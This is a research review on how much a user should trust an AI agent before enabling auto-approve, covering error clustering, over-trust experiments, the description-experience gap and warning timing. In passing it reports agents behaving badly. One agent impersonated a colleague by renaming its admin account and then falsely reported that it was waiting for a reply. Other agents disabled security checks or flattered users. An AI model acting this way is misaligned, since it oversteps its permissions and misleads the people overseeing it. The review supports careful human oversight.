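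There is good evidence that agents' errors cluster within a task. Wang, Wen and colleagues review several studies in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In one older system, the model's edits to files eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks might explain some of that difference, since they cause both the first error and the second. In a stronger test, researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's history, and its later accuracy dropped. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning and estimates that between 20% and 48% of failures on three sets of agent tasks resemble it.

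Agents can also recover. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error then recovered from 57% of later ones, and from 76% when both errors were of the same type. But a weakness may persist from one task to the next. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a run of 500 tasks with 142 confirmed failures, of which 115 resembled at least one later failure, even though the system was adapting during the run.

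Clustered failures make auto-approve riskier for Ana, and an average failure rate doesn't show this. When the agent asks before each action, she has a chance to stop it after the first mistake. With auto-approve on, it might make all ten mistakes before she looks.

### New models and bigger jobs

If the company replaced the agent's model after Ana's first 150 actions, only the last 50 are direct evidence about the current one, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on its failure rate. Discarding the older actions completely is probably too strict, because the new model is likely to resemble the old one or improve on it. Salako and Zhao describe methods for applying evidence from an old system to a new one, but they work only if there are grounds for believing that the new system is no worse.

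A new model can be better in one respect and worse in another. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 while Jones, Wong and colleagues were doing the research for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), and they replaced it with GPT-5. On matched questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when instructed to argue for a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, up from 66%.

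The work may also change. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten openly available models on tasks of different lengths. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that would take a person less than five minutes to 52% on tasks that would take more than two hours. For some models the decline was steeper than independent errors would produce, though that comparison relies on a rough guess about how many more steps a long task needs. The models are no longer the best available, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages. Scores on software tasks halved between the shortest and longest jobs, while scores on document processing barely changed, so someone whose agent mostly edits spreadsheets has less reason to worry about longer tasks.

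Ana's record consists of single actions that she approved one at a time. Once the prompts stop, she will probably hand over longer jobs, since that is much of the point of the setting. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

### Failures nobody notices

Ana has checked only some of the agent's results. If she would notice a fraction d of its failures, her record limits the rate of *noticed* failures to 3/n and the rate of all failures to 3/(n × d). For 200 actions, the limit on all failures is 3% if she notices half of them and 15% if she notices a tenth. The fraction may be lowest for severe failures, since people judge them harder to notice than mild ones.

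Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A user would have seen that the job was unfinished, but might never have learned that the agent had altered the staff directory.

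They also examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, using an AI model to read and label each run. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong. In *SWE-chat*, code that users left entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The owner of a vulnerable website may notice nothing until somebody attacks it.

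### Can people judge an assistant without feedback?

Perhaps a user can sense that an assistant is unreliable even when nobody points out its errors. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, that had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Afterwards, they could change their answers.

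The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one was right half the time. In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each discussion? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
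|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. Students who received feedback relied less on the unhelpful assistant, although 61% still followed it after seeing it get four answers wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how much students relied on it.

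Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made students harder to persuade, because the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The figures in the table come from students who had full conversations with the assistant. Others saw only a one-line hint, which persuaded far fewer of them. With feedback, 67% switched after a helpful record and 21% after an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a gap that could be due to chance.

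The students behind the 67% figure had a better failure-free record than Ana's, because someone had confirmed all four of the assistant's answers. Most of them then let it talk them out of a correct answer they had felt almost certain about. They had correctly learned from feedback that the assistant was usually right, and this made them vulnerable to its first mistake.

In Experiment 4, which recruited adults online and always gave feedback, some participants had a human adviser. Across all discussions, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The AI was already highly persuasive in the first discussion, before it had a record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls when people see errors, instead of building up through successes. If so, most of a user's confidence after two months without seeing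 an error may have been there from the start.

Students who received no feedback still noticed some errors. In the first four discussions of Experiment 3, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own but only 48% of the false ones. Yet they did not treat the unhelpful assistant with more suspicion in the fifth. They seem to have doubted particular answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. Ana may likewise have corrected an odd figure in a spreadsheet without thinking of it as a failure.

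These experiments differ from her situation. Each participant had five short chats in one sitting, and hundreds of interactions over several months might teach people more. Participants were not paid for accuracy. The assistant was arguing for an assigned answer, whereas most agents' mistakes are accidental. Participants were taking advice on quiz questions, and delegating work to an agent may feel quite different. The three student experiments drew on a single American university, and the fourth experiment had no group without feedback.

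Ana's feedback falls between the two conditions in the experiments. If the agent orders the wrong timber, a supplier or carpenter will probably tell her within days, but a faulty formula in the accounts could go unnoticed until she files her taxes. She could choose 50 of the 200 actions at random and check each one thoroughly. If all 50 were sound, the rule of three would give her a limit of 6%, which is looser than 1.5% but would not depend on her happening to notice a failure.

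## How people weigh risks they have read about and risks they have lived with

Ana read the product's warnings about her agent when she signed up, and she has since watched it carry out 200 actions. For more than twenty years, psychologists have compared people who learn about a risk by reading with people who learn about it by trying. Readers tend to choose as if a rare event were more likely than it is, while people who rely on their own trials tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. This difference is called the *description-experience gap*.

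### Reading the odds and trying the buttons

In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students at an Israeli university choices such as this one, in points worth two cents each:

- a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing
- a certain loss of 3 points

Half the students read the odds on a screen and made a *decision from description*. The other half saw two buttons and knew nothing about the odds behind them. Each press showed one randomly drawn outcome and cost nothing. These students pressed as often as they liked and then chose which button to play for real money, making a *decision from experience*.

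The gamble loses 3.2 points on average (10% of 32), so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Each group had just 25 students, but three similar choices also produced differences of 28 percentage points or more.

| Gamble | Certain alternative | Rare event | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after pressing the buttons |
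|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Bad: losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Bad: winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Good: losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Good: winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

Experience made the students bolder when the rare event was bad and more cautious when it was good. Auto-approve resembles the first two rows, because it usually saves a little time and occasionally causes a serious loss. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. Anyone who thinks the chance of losing 32 is below 9.4% (3/32) should gamble, so a student who slightly underestimated that chance could choose the wrong option.

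Psychologists call this the *sampling* design, because people try the options freely and only the last choice counts. In the *partial-feedback* design, every press counts, and people see only what they won or lost. The *full-feedback* design also shows what the other button would have paid. The gap does not depend on free practice. Hertwig and colleagues cite an earlier partial-feedback experiment in which 63% preferred an 80% chance of winning 4 to a certain 3, compared with 20% in a study that stated the odds.

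If Ana had tried the agent on a copy of the shop's files, she would have been sampling. Using it on the real files is closer to partial feedback, since she sees the results of what she allows but not how the work would have gone without the agent. She has something like full feedback on the narrower question of auto-approve, because she allowed all 200 actions and so knows roughly what the agent would have done without asking.

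### How large the gap is

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets from sampling experiments, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 decisions from experience. The review measured the gap by how often people chose as if they gave a rare event too little weight, and separately by how often their choices matched a standard theory of decisions from description. The gap appeared in 21 of 33 usable data sets on the first measure and in 29 of 35 on the second.

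The size of the gap depends heavily on the options. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report that the average gap in the meta-analysis was 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one. This means that about 19 more people in every 100 choose as if the rare event mattered little when they learn from experience than when they read a description. The average falls to 7 points when both options are risky. For events with a probability of 5% or less, it is 13.3 points.

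The 2018 paper itself gives slightly different averages: 20.2 points for choices between a risky option and a safe one, and 7.5 for choices between two risky ones. On its simpler measure, the gap for choices between two risky options is only 2.1 points. This may be because each option can contain its own rare event, so the errors partly cancel.

Ana's choice falls between these cases. Keeping the prompts takes her a predictable minute per action, but it is not completely safe, because she might approve a harmful action by mistake. The 18.7 points may therefore be too high for a choice like hers. The laboratory figures also come from small bets that people settled within minutes, so they can't be used to estimate how many software users choose the wrong setting.

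### Why the two groups choose differently

The simplest explanation is that people stop trying the options too soon. Participants in the meta-analysis typically pressed the buttons 14 times in total before choosing between a risky option and a safe one. Someone who pressed the risky button seven of those times would have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss of 32. The same arithmetic limits what Ana can learn from a clean record. In 36% of all trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared.

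Longer trials help less than one might expect, because more people still see too few rare events than too many. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of some event, and so see it twice on average. Of these people, 285 will see it exactly twice, 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. Real risks are often far rarer. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a side effect that occurs twice in 10,000.

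What the students happened to see strongly influenced their choices. When the rare event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for students who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Small samples explain only part of the gap. When Wulff and colleagues looked at 3,681 trials in which people had seen outcomes about as often as the true odds implied, a gap remained. One of two further causes they considered is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight. It appeared only when participants decided when to stop pressing, which suggests that it comes from when they chose to stop and not from forgetting. Ana is also choosing when to decide, since she wants to switch on auto-approve after two months in which everything seemed to go well. But Wulff and colleagues note that stopping at a convenient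 moment cannot by itself make people give rare events too little weight.

The other possible cause is that people treat probabilities differently depending on how they learn them. According to *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight*, which can differ from its probability. They give small stated probabilities too much weight, so they might treat a 10% chance of losing 32 as if it were 15% or 20%. Some researchers suggested that people give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience, but the evidence is mixed. Twelve analyses found too little weight, while 14 found too much.

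Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes of the gap in a single experiment with decks of coloured cards: a shortage of rare events in what people saw, their attitude to uncertain odds, the form in which they received the odds, and memory. Only the shortage of rare events produced a significant gap by itself, though the researchers found some signs of a smaller gap from a mixture of the other causes. When participants had seen rare events as often as the true odds implied, they gave those events too much weight, even though they had learned from experience. The gambles involved no losses, so the result may not carry over fully to risks like Ana's.

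### Whether the comparison is fair

Other critics argue that part of the gap is a reasonable response to having less information. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, give the example of a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns $12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Launching is better on average if the chance of success is above one in six. If the manager knows that the chance is 20%, she should launch. If she has only watched five similar launches, one of which succeeded, 20% is an estimate. Assuming she had no earlier opinion about the odds, there is a 26% chance that the true rate is below one in six. A manager who knows the odds and one who has only seen five launches have different information, so they may both reasonably choose differently.

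To measure this effect, Klingebiel and Zhu ran two experiments with a total of 513 people. Alongside the usual groups, they included people who had to infer the odds from a record of somebody else's button presses. Having to infer the odds accounted for a third of the gap. The rest was the effect of pressing the buttons in person, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The odds of choosing as if the rare event mattered little were 1.36 times as high for people who pressed the buttons, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.95.

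That result leaves plenty of room for a real effect of personal experience. The experiments also removed the largest known cause of the gap before measuring the rest. Klingebiel and Zhu matched the stated odds to what the button-pressers had seen, and their main analysis left out people who had never seen both outcomes. Statistical uncertainty therefore explains a third of the gap that remained after these steps, not a third of every error that experience causes.

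This dispute matters less for Ana because researchers disagree mainly about people who have met a rare event about as often as it really happens. Ana has not noticed a serious failure, and the experiments leave little doubt that people in her position tend to act as if the event were less likely than it is. Their reasoning may still be sound. In the meta-analysis, missing an outcome made the choice look easy, and people who had missed one chose the option with the better average result so far 89% of the time, compared with 66% for people who had seen every outcome.

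If the problem is Ana's evidence rather than her reasoning, telling her to think harder will not help much. Showing her other users' failure rates would help more, but Hertwig and Wulff conclude that personal experience often outweighs a description when people have both. They also conclude that a description's influence depends on when people receive it.

### The hot-stove effect

Experience can also make people too cautious. A cat that has sat on a hot stove may never go near a stove again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this the *hot-stove effect* and used it to explain why people and organisations can appear averse to risk. The effect occurs because a person who wrongly believes an option is bad avoids it and never gets the information that would correct the belief (Rich and Gureckis, 2015, *The Attentional Learning Trap and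 How to Avoid It*).

Suppose 1,000 newcomers each let an agent take 20 actions, and the agent fails on average once in 200 actions. About 95 newcomers will see a failure. For them, the agent has failed at least ten times as often as its true rate, and if they stop using it, they will never learn they were unlucky. The other 905 have seen no failures and may overestimate the agent's reliability, but they keep using it. Within another 500 actions, about 92% of them will have seen a failure and can revise their opinion.

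*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that this can happen even when a person only uses an option less, without quitting it. In its example, an option pays zero on average, with good and bad results equally likely. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. If the first two averaged +1, the ten further results will on average bring the overall figure down to 1/6. If they averaged −1, the one further result will on average bring it up only to −2/3, which is four times as far from the true value of zero.

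About 59% of these learners end up underrating the option, even though they simply average what they saw. Among learners who properly account for sample size, the average estimate is correct, but Denrell proves that in the standard case most of them still end up too pessimistic if they take larger samples after good results.

These models assume that people see the result of every trial, which is doubtful for AI agents because their failures may go unnoticed. Using a tool normally corrects overconfidence in it, but only if the user sees its failures. Ana could switch on auto-approve because she overestimates the agent, use it heavily for a year and never discover her mistake.

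A user who abandons the agent after a failure learns nothing more about it, but one who goes back to approval prompts still sees what it proposes and can judge whether the failure was a freak event. Showing people the results of the option they turned down gives them a similar chance to correct an impression left by bad luck.

People harmed by a risk they cannot avoid often become less cautious again over time. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers accelerated, braked and turned less sharply after a severe collision. Their caution lasted at least two months. Risky driving rebounded in the third month, although it stayed below its level before the crash. One interpretation is that each uneventful journey weakened the collision's influence. An employee who has to keep using an agent after it damages a file might become less cautious in the same way.

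### Users who have met an agent's failures

There is little direct evidence on whether these patterns apply to AI agents. The closest study is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers began with 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure, ranging from excessive flattery to disabling a security check to finish a task. They then recruited 73 people who frequently delegated work to agents and showed each short written scenarios for five kinds of failure.

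For each kind of failure, participants said whether they had experienced it, thought it plausible without having experienced it, or thought it implausible. They also rated how severe it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again, all on five-point scales. Of the 365 sets of ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who thought it plausible, and 64 from people who thought it implausible.

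People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate afterwards. The differences in severity ratings and willingness were even larger in comparison with people who thought the failure implausible.

Mittal and colleagues liken this result to the description-experience gap, but the resemblance is loose. In the laboratory, experience makes people bolder mainly because they have seen too little of the rare event, whereas the experienced users in this study had seen it. Students who experienced a bad outcome as often as expected became less willing to gamble, but these users were more willing to delegate. Mittal and colleagues also asked how bad a failure was, while the button experiments recorded choices, which depend on how likely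 a loss seems as well as how much it hurts. A closer parallel is the way healthy people overestimate how unhappy dialysis would make them.

The study cannot establish that experiencing a failure caused the milder ratings. People who are less bothered by agents' mistakes probably use agents more and so encounter more mistakes. The analysis adjusted for differences between participants and between kinds of failure, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Participants may also have had different events in mind. Someone whose agent once edited an extra file may base their rating of "acting outside the task" on that minor incident, while someone without such a memory can rely only on the scenario.

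The choice of participants creates a larger problem. All of them had delegated to agents before, and they rated their frequency of use at 4.73 out of 5 on average. Anyone who gave up agents after a disaster was unlikely to be in the study. The hot-stove effect predicts that these missing people would be the most pessimistic, so the survey may make experience look more reassuring than it is. Almost half the participants were also software engineers, who can often undo an agent's changes with a single command, while Ana may not be able to undo an email to a supplier.

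Even the low severity ratings are hard to interpret. One participant discarded everything an agent had done outside its task and made the intended change by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious. This might show that experienced users know how to contain damage, or equally that they have become used to redoing work.

### Severe failures and the ones people notice

Participants in the same study rated 23 kinds of failure, and they tended to expect the more severe ones to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Bypassing security controls had the highest average severity, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing private information, at 4.14. Asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.93. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not measurements of how often people catch each failure, and participants may have rated some failures as severe partly because they were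 hidden. But if these opinions are roughly right, Ana's clean record over 200 actions is weakest as evidence about the most severe failures, because those are the ones she is least likely to notice.

Participants also reported experiencing easily noticed failures more often. Of the 17 people who rated excessive agreement with the user, 15 had experienced it, compared with 5 of 17 for bypassed security controls and 1 of 14 for exposed information. Some of this difference must reflect how often the failures happen, but some may arise because people who didn't know their agents had bypassed a control were counted as inexperienced.

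Forgetting made the record even less complete. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific, relevant failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. If the company asked Ana whether her agent had ever failed, she might honestly say no and then recognise several items on a list. Her record could seem free of failures partly because she has forgotten some.

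Experience also changed what people proposed to do about failures. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to suggest clearer instructions and more manual checking. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic. That may be true of the checking, but Lemkin's instructions, written in capital letters, did not prevent his agent's failure, so changing permissions may be a better response than writing clearer instructions.

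### Which way each group is likely to err

The laboratory evidence suggests that newcomers will be too cautious about rare failures if they have read specific accounts of them. People usually judge a danger more likely when a warning lists specific forms of it, such as lost files and leaked records, than when it describes the danger only in general terms. But many newcomers have read only that the service may make errors. Hertwig and Wulff point out that research on the description-experience gap doesn't cover people who have neither a description nor experience. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that such newcomers may start out too trusting.

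Users who have never seen a failure are the most likely to accept too much risk. They have usually seen too few actions to encounter a rare failure, and their experience so far makes accepting the risk look like an easy choice. This applies much more to a deleted customer list than to a clumsy sentence on a web page, because Ana would probably have seen clumsy sentences by now if the agent often wrote them. The warning she read at the start gives her some protection, though perhaps not much after two months of uneventful use.

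Users who stop using the agent after noticing a failure, or use it much less, will tend to remain too cautious because they see little that could change their minds. Those who keep using it may be too cautious for a while and then relax, as the young drivers did, whether or not the agent has improved.

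## Why warnings lose force after safe use

Ana's warnings came before her 200 clean actions. Another customer might have the same two months of good results but read the same warnings only at the end. That customer would know the same things as Ana but might be less cautious. In several experiments, people took more risks when a warning came after good experience than when it came first.

### Warned at the start or halfway through

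Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, had 62 people choose between two unmarked on-screen buttons 100 times. The safe button always paid $0.10. The risky button paid $0.13, but each press had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Before they began, some participants, chosen at random, read a warning that stated this chance. The others read it after 50 presses, with an added sentence saying it had been true from the start.

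Until the warning appeared, the late group pressed the risky button 84% of the time. In the second half, when everyone had read the warning and had already pressed a button 50 times, the late group took the risk 19 percentage points more often than the early group. A gap of that size would turn up about one time in ten even if timing made no difference, so the first experiment is weak evidence by itself. The researchers left out four people who had lost the $15, because they wanted to study people like Ana, the large majority who never experience the event that a warning describes.

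People who read the warning early had also pressed the risky button less and so had seen fewer of its good results, which alone might have made them more cautious. In the second experiment, the screen showed after every press what both buttons would have paid, so everyone saw the same 50 pairs of results before the second half. The gap grew to 27 points. Leaving out participants who hit the $15 loss could also distort the comparison, because bold people are more likely to hit it. The third experiment hid any such loss until the end, which let the researchers keep all 46 participants, and the gap was 25 points.

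| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Risky choices in second half, warned at start | Risky choices in second half, warned halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | – | 44% | about 63% |
| 2 | 67 | Results of both buttons shown | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | 46 | Any loss hidden until the end | 46% | 71% |
| 4 | 60 | First 50 results watched, not chosen | 77% | No significant difference |

### Why the order should not matter

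Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the same answer in whatever order the evidence arrives. A person starts with a belief about how likely some failure rate r is. She multiplies it by the chance, if r were the true rate, of reading this warning and then by the chance of seeing 50 good results. She then rescales the products so that her beliefs about all the possible rates add up to 100%. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so an ideal Bayesian who is warned late ends up with the same belief as one who is warned early.

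The 50 good results should also have made very little difference to what participants believed. Suppose a participant thinks it equally likely that the risky button loses once in 1,000 presses, as warned, and that it never loses. Fifty good results are certain if the button never loses and 95% likely if the warning is true (0.999⁵⁰), so her confidence in the warning should fall from 50% to 49%. By the same calculation, Ana's 200 clean actions would lower her confidence from 50% to 45%.

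This argument assumes that the timing of a warning carries no information about the risk. That was true in the laboratory, because the late group learned that the risk had been there all along. But a company that adds a warning in the third month may have discovered a problem or just released a riskier version. Users would then have good reason to take a late warning more seriously than an early one, whereas the participants took it less seriously.

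### First impressions and habit

Barron and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. One is a *primacy effect*, in which people give a warning more weight when it is the first thing they learn. The other is an *initial history effect*, in which people tend to stay with the button they start out choosing, whether it is safe or risky.

Participants tended to repeat their recent choices. Those whose last five presses had all been risky took the risk again about 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for those whose last five had all been safe. To separate this habit from primacy, the researchers pooled the first three experiments and compared early-warned and late-warned people who had made the same recent choices. The late-warned group was still about 7 percentage points more likely to take the risk on any given press, a difference the researchers attribute to primacy.

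On the first press after the late warning, old habits accounted for about four fifths of the gap between the groups. Their share fell to less than a fifth after 25 more presses and to almost nothing by the end. The 7 points from primacy did not fade, and their effect grew because each extra risky choice made the next one more likely. Over the whole second half, primacy accounted for 70% to 90% of the gap, depending on how the researchers modelled habit.

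That division is less certain than the gap, because the analysis looked back only five presses, so a habit built over all 50 would count as primacy. *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard* also found that people tended to repeat their earlier choices but otherwise learned from the outcomes they saw, on average, much as a Bayesian would. The evidence for habit is therefore stronger than the evidence that people discount a warning because it came second.

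The fourth experiment removed habit as a factor. For the first 50 rounds, participants pressed a third button that showed what the other two would have paid, with no money at stake. They started choosing for real in round 51. An early warning had no significant advantage in this setup, and people who had received one still took the risk 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning works only if people are already making decisions when they get it. On this account, a user who reads a warning and then watches a demonstration video would gain little from having read it first.

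### Whether the cautious group chose better

The early warning made people safer, but it didn't necessarily improve their choices, because the risky button was worth more on average, at about 11.5 cents a press against 10 for the safe one. Someone who pressed the risky button 100 times had a 90% chance of finishing with $13 and a 10% chance of hitting the loss, which would usually leave her about $2 down. Pressing the safe button 100 times guaranteed $10. Whenever the warning came, a person should have ignored it if she wanted the most money on average and heeded it if she hated the thought of losing $15.

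The fifth experiment therefore tested what people choose when they know everything in advance. Fifty participants read a full description of both buttons and decided how to use 100 presses. Among those who had to commit all 100 to one button, 28% chose the risky one. Those who could divide their presses gave 24% of them to the risky button, and only one person used both buttons. Barron and colleagues infer that early warnings move people towards the level of risk they really prefer.

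That inference is plausible, but because of the description-experience gap, a written description is not a neutral test of what people prefer. The fifth group may have been too cautious, just as the late-warned groups may have been too bold. The researchers reply that people who plan many plays at once usually prefer the option with the higher average payoff, which makes the fifth group's refusal stronger evidence. The experiments do show that the same facts in a different order can change a person's choice. Some participants must therefore have chosen for reasons other than the odds and their feelings about losing money, but it is harder to say whether those were the early-warned or the late-warned.

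### Later experiments

The largest follow-up, *Better early than never*, supports early warning. In its three experiments with 1,037 people, descriptions had more influence before experience than after it. People who read the description first were not swayed even by rare events they then saw for themselves. They seem to have gained their experience by sampling the options, much like the participants in Barron and colleagues' fourth experiment, which suggests that an early warning can help even without real decisions. The sixty people in that fourth experiment may have been too few to show this effect.

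Weiss‐Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2020), in *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice*, also found that descriptions had less effect on people with more experience when people saw only the results of their own choices. When people also saw what the other option would have paid, descriptions had more effect on those with more experience. This conflicts with Barron and colleagues' second experiment, in which people saw both results and the early warning still worked better. Ana has had something close to full feedback on auto-approve, so the disagreement matters for her.

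*What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience* reported an experiment with two unexpected results. A warning could make people take more risk, and the amount of experience they had before seeing it made no difference. One possible reason for the increased risk-taking is that a precise warning can be reassuring. Someone who vaguely fears that an agent might wreck her accounts may relax on learning that this happens once in 10,000 actions, and if her fear was exaggerated, the warning has corrected it.

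Together, these studies make it likely that safe experience weakens a later warning in many settings, but not all. They do not support a company in assuming that the warning is weakened by the same amount for everyone who was warned late.

### Patients who were already taking the drug

Barron and colleagues' best example from outside the laboratory is cisapride, a drug for stomach and bowel complaints that could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, its strongest label warning, use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. People who had already taken the drug without harm seem to have carried on as before.

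Barron and colleagues date the warning to 1995, but their figures come from *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000), which studied the effect of FDA action in June 1998. *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs in a US Managed Care Population* (Guo, Jones and colleagues) also lists label changes and letters to doctors in February and October 1995. By 1998, a first-time patient could therefore have had a doctor who had prescribed cisapride for years and had already received two rounds of warnings. The figures may mainly reflect that doctors find it easier not to start a treatment than to stop one that is working.

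Repeat users may also have had better reasons for discounting the warning than the participants in the experiments. Cisapride was dangerous mainly for people who had certain other illnesses or took certain other medicines. A patient who had taken it for a year without trouble had learned something about her own body, whereas a participant learned almost nothing about a button from 50 good presses. But the patient's safe year would no longer be good evidence once she was prescribed one of those other medicines. A user who connects an AI agent to her bank account after months of using it for spreadsheets is in a similar position.

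Product recalls show a similar pattern. Barron and colleagues cite research in which owners were less likely to respond to a recall the longer they had owned the product, even after allowing for how hard they were to contact. Some of these owners may never have taken in the notice. *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* (Conzola, 2003) describes a "familiarity effect" in which people are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey a product's warnings the more familiar they are with the product.

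Conzola notes that how familiar people feel with a product is only loosely related to how much they have used it. In two of his experiments, advertisements made people feel that they knew a product better but did not make them any worse at remembering its warnings. A newcomer who has watched a dozen videos of an AI agent at work might therefore feel like an experienced user without ever having used one.

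### News of disasters elsewhere

When a user's own good record makes a risk seem small, reports of other people's bad luck can increase risk-taking further. Newell, Rakow and colleagues found this effect in *Rare disaster information can increase risk-taking* (2016). Their participants chose 400 times where to live among three simulated villages. One was safe but gave few points. The other two gave more, but disasters occasionally destroyed houses, and the occupants lost many points. In one of these villages, small disasters struck in about 10 rounds out of 100. In the other, a disaster struck in about 1 round out of 100 and hit nearly every house. The risk to any single house was the same in both.

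All the participants knew these odds, but some heard only about damage to their own house, some about their whole village, and some about all the villages. The group that heard about all the villages took the most risk. In an article on the UNSW website, Newell suggested that complete reports reinforced the impression that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas".

A registered replication that the same team published in 2019 did not find the predicted increase in risk-taking, according to *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022). The team had fixed the method and the prediction before collecting the data. The replication had 242 participants, about twice as many as the two original experiments combined, and compared people who had news of all the villages with people who had news only of their own. A company therefore has no good reason to fear that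 publishing its agents' failures will make users reckless, though the replication doesn't show that it would make them careful either.

Liang and colleagues' analysis may help explain why distant news might do little. They pooled seven experiments in these villages, with 841 participants. When a disaster hit a participant's own house, she became about 50 percentage points more likely to move in the next round. When it hit only her neighbours, the increase was 14 points in the village with rare, large disasters and 8 in the one with frequent, small ones. When it hit another village, there was no detectable change.

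After their first loss, people were also more likely to leave the village with rare, large disasters (52%) than the village with small ones (28%), although the risk to each house was identical. The proportion who moved fell from 70% in the first round after a disaster to 25% in the second. Nearly a third of all participants suffered at least three disasters, with the odds displayed on the screen throughout. Some of them may have been taking a sensible risk, because in half of the rounds the risky villages paid almost as well on average as the safe one.

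### Timing and wording for an AI agent

None of these studies tested warnings on an AI product, so any advice to a company that makes one is an inference from studies of buttons, pills and simulated villages. The evidence favours warning users when they first make a real choice about permissions. A paragraph in the terms of service is early enough, but the user has nothing to decide at that point. Where auto mode is the default, as it is on most Claude Code plans, the notice in the first session is probably the most important one, because every uneventful session after it builds the habit that a later notice would have to overcome.

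Ana's case is less clear. A warning on the auto-approve page would come early for that setting, which she has never used, but late for the agent, which she has used 200 times. The late group, by contrast, had already taken the same risk for 50 rounds when they were warned about it. Ana has kept the prompts on for two months, and that habit favours leaving them on, but her habit of clicking "allow" may favour turning on auto-approve. We can't tell from the experiments which habit would matter more when she reads the page.

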